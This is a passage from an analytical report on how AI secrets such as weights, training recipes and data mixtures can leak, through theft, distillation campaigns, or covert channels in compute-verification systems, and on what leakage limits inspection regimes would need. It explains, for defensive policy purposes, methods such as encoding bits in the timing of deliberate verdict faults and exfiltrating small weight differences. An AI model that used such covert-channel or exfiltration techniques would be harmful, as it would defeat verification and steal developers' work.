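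The researchers used TinyLoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study, so the real gain on this test may be much smaller.

For harder tests, which leave more room for improvement, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on 8,523 difficult problems. The table shows some of the results, with sizes calculated at 16 bits per number.

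| Numbers trained | Size of the change | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, 26 bytes gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights, and 392 bytes gave 87%. The AIME column is the least reliable because that exam has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds over three points.

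These 26 bytes can't contain the mathematics the model uses. Morris and colleagues suggest that the public model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Their other results are consistent with this. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform as well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. Training on worked solutions instead of rewards required changes 100 to 1,000 times as large. *Tina*, a study of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also found that reinforcement learning with small LoRA changes could make the model competitive with other reasoning models built on the same base.

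A rival would save very little by stealing the GSM8K result. The model and the problems are public, and the training involved only about 90,000 answers. A small difference is valuable only if the training behind it was expensive or used problems the rival doesn't have.

Nobody has shown that frontier training leaves differences this small. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and they suggest that a handful might be enough for many tasks in a model with a trillion parameters, but that is far beyond what they tested, and they tested only mathematics. Frontier developers also train on worked examples, which carry much more information than rewards. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising such text takes around one bit per token. If DeepSeek's 800,000 further examples for R1 averaged 5,000 tokens, memorising them would take 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.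 That is less than a thousandth of R1's size at 8 bits per weight, but about 20 million times as much as 26 bytes. There is also no small difference to steal when a company pretrains a new model from scratch.

The thief also needs the original model, which the leading US companies do not publish, but may already have it from an earlier theft. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss suggests that the company built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, so someone who had already stolen that base model would have needed only the difference between the two models' weights to obtain o1. Even then, a company that trains all its weights in the usual way has no 26-byte version on its disks. An insider would have to produce one, probably with a separate training run.

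### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.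 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates how much text this involved. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At four bytes a token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, roughly the size of a model with a trillion weights. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, the total would be about 65 gigabytes.

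The campaigns have since grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had named seven laboratories and linked 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba. If those exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, they total 6 to 15 terabytes, which is probably larger than the weights of the models that produced them.

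Distillation on this scale is a large leak, but it is an exception to the safety of weights because a cap on outgoing data can't stop it. The text leaves as ordinary answers to customers, which the cap has to let through. The company therefore has to work out which customers are copying. Anthropic looks for signs such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts.

A single skill may require much less text. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which about a thousand examples were enough to teach a model to reason. At 10,000 tokens each, these would come to 40 megabytes. The loss through distillation is therefore gradual, and the first examples of a skill the rival lacks are probably the most valuable. A verifier that kept a model's full answers to several thousand test questions would have a useful training set, so the sealed computer should release only the scores.

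### How much copying explains

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. In September, the US government went further. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to their other work. The agencies say distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, and that DeepSeek used it to train R1 and V3.

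In Senate testimony that April, Toner said distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese companies can follow American ones so closely. Distillation mostly supplies training data, and a company still has to do the rest of the training itself. Toner called Chinese researchers genuinely innovative, and pointed to hacking and disloyal employees as other ways for secrets to reach China. Toner thought it was unclear from public evidence how much distillation contributes.

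Lambert gives technical reasons for a similar conclusion. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own answers, so answers from Claude can't replace them. Generating those answers takes most of the compute. Training on a strong model's answers sometimes even makes the other model worse. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but thought the volumes collected by the other two companies could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of such examples for its open model, Olmo 3.

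In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (posted as natolambert), Lambert later argued that distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics. Distillation provides the first examples, which are followed by a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. The more that process contributes to a model's final performance, the less distillation matters. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would temporarily set back some labs, especially independent ones.

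The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company could make distillation the core of its strategy and still owe most of its models' performance to other work. The number of exchanges measures how much effort went into distillation, not how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic sells the model and campaigns for export controls, while Lambert builds open models and depends on freely available training data.

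The best evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. Until someone publishes such a test for a frontier model, Toner's view seems the best supported. Distillation can save a company months of work on particular skills, but it doesn't explain how Chinese companies pretrain their models or run reinforcement learning at scale. DeepSeek and Moonshot have described much of that work in their papers.

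### One stolen model or every later model

A company that distils Claude still has to train its own model and may end up with a poor imitation, whereas a thief with the weights has the model itself. Toner points out that the thief doesn't need the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can modify the model freely. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Training a model with a trillion weights may take tens of thousands of H100s, but at 8 bits per weight the model fits into the memory of 16 with some room to spare, and a criminal group could rent those.

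A thief cannot run an algorithmic insight but can apply it to successive generations of models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify as its advantage. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned the technique before its publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

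Suppose a stolen model cost $200 million to train, while a stolen insight halves the compute needed for any training run. A rival that had planned runs of $100 million, $300 million and $900 million over the next three years would save $650 million with the insight, as long as it would not have discovered the same thing itself in that time. The stolen model would save this rival at most $200 million and would probably be out of date by the second year. For a group that can't train large models, the stolen model is worth far more than the insight.

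Stolen weights can also help the thief build later models. The thief can continue training from them, or train new models on the stolen model's outputs without needing accounts that the owner could block. A stolen model good at AI research could also help the thief find new insights. Toner notes that leading companies increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate their work. For a rival with enough chips, the most valuable weights to steal may therefore be those of a model the company has never sold.

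## What leakage limits an inspection regime would need for each secret

Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would move almost all AI chips in the United States and China into data centres that both governments can audit. To check what the chips are doing, auditors would use a replay server, which reruns recorded samples of the prover's work. The verifier has to trust this machine, so in the simplest arrangement the verifier supplies it. The prover's model, code and customer data would then pass through a machine that the prover has no reason to trust.

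In an online discussion of the plan in August 2026, a reader worried less about the weights than about sensitive text from customers and algorithmic secrets, which can be short. Limiting the server's hidden transmissions to 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) a second would protect the weights, since leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a quarter of a second, a one-kilobyte training recipe in 8 seconds, and a megabyte of training code in a little over two hours.

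One of the plan's authors agreed that this could be a problem, especially in versions less transparent than the default, which makes most of this material public. The author suggested treating how little such a server could leak as an open research question. The reply is reasonable for the default version, although the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* keeps some datasets and hyperparameters secret even there. The reply does not help governments that want inspections without revealing their companies' methods.

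Defenders could afford a leakage limit close to a kilobit a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that holding hidden transmissions to single-digit kilobits a second would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's price. The estimate comes from a three-week literature survey and concerns a prover that smuggles data past monitors at its own site. That target makes sense in this case because a few kilobits a second are of little use for secretly training a large model.

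A limit of 5 kilobits a second is far too loose for leaks to the verifier, because it would allow 20 gigabytes a year. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by the same researcher, acknowledges that leaking even fewer than ten bits may matter where the verifier's programmable devices handle weights and training data. But that equipment might fit into three server racks, which the parties could guard much more strictly than a whole data centre.

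### From value curves to limits

To set a leakage limit, a prover has to decide how much of a secret it can tolerate losing and how long the secret has to last. The maximum leakage rate is the tolerable loss divided by this shelf life. The table assumes that a prover can tolerate losing roughly a tenth of a valuable secret's worth, and more if rivals could easily find the secret themselves. The shelf lives are also assumptions.

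| Secret | Length | Shelf life | Tolerable total | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an unreleased method works | 1 bit | 6 months | Far below 1 bit | No freely chosen answers |
| Training recipe, settings formula, new design idea or filtering rule | 300 to 8,000 bits as text; 10 bits as a choice among 1,000 ideas that both sides know | 1 year | Far below 1 bit | No freely chosen answers |
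| Compute total of one model | 3 to 4 bits | 1 year | 0.7 bits | 0.7 bits a year |
| Data mixture | 17 bits | 1 year | 1 bit | 1 bit a year |
| Width, depth and parameter count | 14 bits | Any | All 14 bits | None needed |
| Key to encrypted weights | 256 bits | 2 years | 128 bits | 64 bits a year |
| 26,000 mathematics problems with answers | 40 million bits | 2 years | 4 million bits | 5,500 bits a day |
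| Weights of a model trained from scratch | 8 trillion bits | 2 years | 80 billion bits | 1,300 bits a second |

The limits in the top two rows are so strict because these secrets can show early loss. Suppose a rival is searching a list of possible recipes, and a hint names the correct half of the list six times in ten. The hint carries only 0.03 bits, but the rival can shorten the average search by 10% by starting with that half. A single freely chosen yes or no can carry more than 30 times as much information. In practice, then, nobody who wants to leak these secrets may influence any answer that leaves the sealed computer.

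The limit for a compute total can be slightly higher. A leak of 0.7 bits narrows a tenfold range to a fourfold one, which is still too wide to confirm that one company is four times as efficient as another. For the data mixture, one bit halves a search that costs only about 2% as much as a training run. If 128 bits of the key leak, a rival who can try 2^80 keys still faces 2^48 times as many possibilities as it can search. The limit for weights allows 1% of the file to leak, which is nearly useless to a thief. That limit does not cover weights that differ only slightly from a model the rival already has, because the difference can be a short secret.

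The leakage limit for the weights is 40 billion times the limit for the data mixture. A replay server that leaks a kilobit a second would meet the limit for the weights, but would exceed the yearly limit for the data mixture in a thousandth of a second. The parties can't set a separate limit for each secret if all the secrets pass through the same machine, because a strategic sender would use the machine's whole leakage capacity to send the most damaging fact it could reach. The machine's output therefore has to meet the strictest limit of any secret it handles.

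### What 22 verdicts a day can carry

Suppose only a pass or a fail leaves the sealed computer, 22 times a day. Those 8,030 verdicts a year can carry at most 8,030 bits, or about one kilobyte. Dean's security measure, from the AI 2027 forecast, would allow that much every month. A third possible outcome, such as "no result", would raise the yearly maximum to 1.6 kilobytes.

Leakage reaches the ceiling only if someone controls the verdicts, makes passes and fails equally likely, and uses their order to encode a secret. An honest verdict depends only on whether the prover kept the rule. If the verifier was already 99.9% sure that each check would pass, a year of passes carries about 12 bits, all of them about compliance. An honest fail carries more information, but the agreement entitles the verifier to it.

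A sender that failed half of all checks would also attract attention at once, so it would do better to cause a few faults that look accidental. In *A system overview*, computers trusted by different parties each work out the verdict, and nothing is sent unless they agree. A dishonest computer therefore can't send a false verdict on its own, but it can force a disagreement. *A system overview* counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and proposes that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

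A fault can carry more than one bit if the sender can choose when it happens. A single fault placed among 8,030 verdicts can carry log2(8,030), or about 13 bits, and three faults can carry about 36 bits in total. A regime that tolerates three faults a year could therefore leak two data mixtures, each the length of Llama 3's.

The parties can shrink this leak without weakening the checks by having the sealed computer release fewer answers, because the verifier's confidence depends on how many samples the computer examines. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the prover's records are false, and the computer can report all 3,000 results as one verdict. Twelve monthly verdicts carry at most 12 bits a year, or under 4 bits if exactly one of them reports a fault. With monthly verdicts, however, the verifier might not learn of a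 violation for a month.

Twelve bits is still too many for the most sensitive secrets in the table. For those, the parties also need good reason to believe that no strategic sender controls the answers.

### Which secrets the verifier's equipment handles

A secret that never enters the verifier's equipment can't leak from it. Designs for verifying AI agreements differ in how much they keep out.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a design based on hashes and selective checks. AI chips occasionally save the weights they hold and record a hash of them. The prover also submits hashes of its training transcript, which contains the data, the hyperparameters and a series of intermediate weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For a prover with 100,000 chips, about 770 samples a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations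 within a month of its end. The prover then loads the original transcript into an isolated cluster that both parties trust. The cluster re-runs parts of the training and reports only whether the transcript was genuine and followed the rules.

Outside the cluster, the verifier sees only hashes. These protect long files well, but a hash of a short secret can reveal it. If a prover hashed a learning rate by itself and the verifier expected one of 16 values, the verifier could hash all 16 and see which one matched. The prover can prevent this by adding a long random number to anything short before hashing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else went out with it. The number of hashes may still show how busy the data centre is,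 and Daley's warning about repeated reports applies to hashes too.

The short secrets (the recipe, settings, data mixture and architecture) are all exposed inside Shavit's cluster, so their safety depends on what information leaves it. The result of checking a rule can also reveal a method. One of Shavit's examples would forbid a model from exceeding a certain score if its reinforcement learning on programming had used more than a set amount of compute. An accurate report of a fail would disclose that the prover relied heavily on this method.

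Shavit also suggests that verifiers build up secret collections of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps some of its detection methods secret. A prover that doesn't know the tests can't prepare a false record to pass them, but it also can't check them for leaks, and a verifier free to write any test can ask about any secret. To solve this, the verifier could wait until the prover has submitted its hashes, then show it each test before running it. The prover can no longer change its records by then, so showing it the test is safe, although the verifier can surprise it with each test only once.

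The prover could also run the replay server on its own hardware, so that the verifier handles no code or weights. The verifier would check hashes to confirm that the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs, and that each job stayed within agreed limits on data and compute. Answering a customer takes very little data or compute, and one of the method's designers argues that any large training run would exceed limits set for ordinary answers by a factor of at least a million.

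This arrangement protects recipes, data mixtures and design ideas better than the others. The agreed limits on each job would still give rivals a rough idea of how much compute an answer takes, and so of the model's size, but that information is worth little. But the arrangement can only distinguish training from ordinary use. Because the verifier never sees the code, it can't check whether a permitted training run followed rules about methods or data.

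Zero-knowledge proofs could allow a detailed check without the verifier's machines ever handling the hidden data. But the standard systems that *A system overview* describes hide only the weights. They publish the number of layers and other details of the architecture, because each proof follows the structure of the model. A proof about training would probably expose the training method for the same reason. An AI developer needs more help hiding the architecture than the weights, because the weights are already hard to leak, while a rival could immediately use a new design idea revealed by the architecture.

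Researchers have built proofs that also hide the architecture and reveal only the model's approximate scale, but they built them for convolutional networks, which are used mainly on images. Proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on a single chip, but the computing time is manageable because the verifier needs only a sample. By the paper's calculation, a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the model's answers broke the rules.

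Trusted hardware, meaning chips with built-in security features, can sign a statement of which code it ran. Baker and colleagues say this approach gives the clearest view of what AI chips do, but warn that it has unsolved technical problems and that one side may not trust the suppliers. The signature identifies the code by its hash, so someone must already have read and approved the code. If the verifier does this for software that only runs finished models, the prover may reveal little. But training code changes constantly, and a verifier who approved each version would learn every new technique as it appeared. A hidden flaw in the chip could also expose the weights and data.

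Inspectors can also use methods that don't involve computers. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification, partly because these need little new technology. But the facts people remember are mostly short secrets, and an hour of conversation can reveal as much information as 22 verdicts a day could in 50 years. Interviews therefore need a narrow list of questions and a representative of the prover in the room, though that person's presence would make it harder for staff to report a violation.

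### What warhead inspection teaches

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Nuclear states classify the mass and isotopic composition (the proportions of the element's different forms) of the plutonium in a warhead, which are only a few numbers. An inspector can measure the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it holds a real warhead, but the raw measurement could disclose those numbers.

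Engineers therefore built instruments that show inspectors only a pass or a fail. *A system overview* describes two of them, CIVET and TRIS, which both keep the sensitive data inside the instrument. CIVET analyses the radiation with jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed version of the measurement.

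AI inspections could adopt the same separation between what the machine measures and what people see, and the practice of fixing the question in advance. An inspector who could keep changing the threshold would need six pass-or-fail answers to identify a warhead's mass among 64 possible values, and could work out a compute total the same way.

The simplicity of the instruments is much harder to copy. A warhead detector has one unchanging task, whereas an AI auditing computer has to re-run parts of large models and accept new programs as the rules change. *A system overview* reports that after three decades of trying, arms control researchers have not built a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very minimal chip. The paper's design therefore uses several computers that check one another, each trusted by only one party. This is a plausible substitute, but nobody has tested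 the whole system against a capable state.

AI inspectors would also make far more checks. According to *A system overview*, the system would screen millions of workloads a day, so even a very low error rate would produce regular false alarms. Each investigation of a false alarm could expose more of the prover's records, so a verifier that wanted those records might have a reason to cause false alarms.

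AI is an easier case than nuclear warheads in two respects. A hash can show that two model files are identical without revealing anything else about them, and physical warheads have no equivalent. AI secrets also go out of date sooner, so small leaks have less time to add up than they do for a warhead's design, which may stay sensitive for decades. However, a rival with enough chips can try out a stolen training recipe the next day, while a state that learns a warhead's mass still needs plutonium to build one.

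### Delaying, withholding or sharing recipes

Instead of enforcing such strict limits, the parties could delay the release of sensitive information. Even a method that doubles efficiency may keep its owner ahead for less than five months, so details released after a year would usually do much less harm. But a verifier that waits five months may be too late, because a developer with 25,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in about four months. *A system overview* notes that penalties deter cheating only if they come in time.

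The parties could avoid part of this problem by delaying only the details. The prover would submit hashes immediately and the sealed computer would issue prompt verdicts, but the records behind them would stay closed until the recipe was old. The verifier could then examine the records with better software than existed at the time of the run. Some violations would be caught late, but a prover who expects a later examination has more reason to comply now. The prover would have to store the transcripts until then, and each set of intermediate weights may be terabytes in size.

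A second option is to keep training recipes out of what the verifier inspects. Plan A would already separate data centres that only run approved models from those used for research, and verifiers would not need to see recipes at the first kind. At the research sites, a verifier could count chips and measure total compute without reading any code. But many proposed rules concern how developers train their models, and a verifier who can't examine the recipe can't tell whether a model learned from dangerous data or whether its reasoning will stay readable to people.

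An evaluator at METR wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about how narrow access limited its work. METR had to justify each question to AI companies by showing a clear link to the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes. It could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process, that might have uncovered a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. A prover who decides what counts as a recipe could also hide a violation under that label.

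Governments could go further and ban large-scale AI research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists this as one of its four options and says chip declarations and physical inspections could enforce it without access to anyone's algorithms. Old secrets would still need protection, but large research projects would produce no new ones. The ban would also prevent anyone from training new frontier models, including models that might be safer.

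Plan A instead recommends, as its default option, opening almost all code, experiments and documentation from the leading AI projects to the public. The AI Futures Project argues that outside experts could then check companies' safety claims, and that companies would have less reason to race for new algorithms that competitors would see immediately. Weights would remain secret, protected by a cap of about 1 megabyte a second on all data leaving the research data centres.

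Even under that cap, a terabyte could leave in less than 12 days. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, this would be true only if a thief could hide stolen data in no more than about a thousandth of the traffic. The plan makes hiding data harder by publishing a copy of everything that leaves.

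The main argument against sharing is that it also helps developers outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to track down 98.5% of existing chips, which could leave 1.5% in secret projects. If those projects received a year of improvements at the sixfold annual rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, they could do what 9% of the chips could have done before. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it considers poor regulation more dangerous, and it also proposes limiting the discovery of new algorithms. It expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to object. The METR evaluator, who favours sharing, concedes that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China.

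Secrecy may protect less than its supporters hope, because staff can also leak secrets. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to others under full sharing, 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. The project calls these figures very rough and says that its members are not security experts. Even so, the gap between the last two figures illustrates that people can carry a recipe out in their heads. If researchers can change jobs and talk to friends, reducing an inspection's leakage from 12 bits a year to one may make little difference to how soon a rival learns the recipe. The strictest limits are justified only for secrets that the prover can also keep its own staff from leaking.
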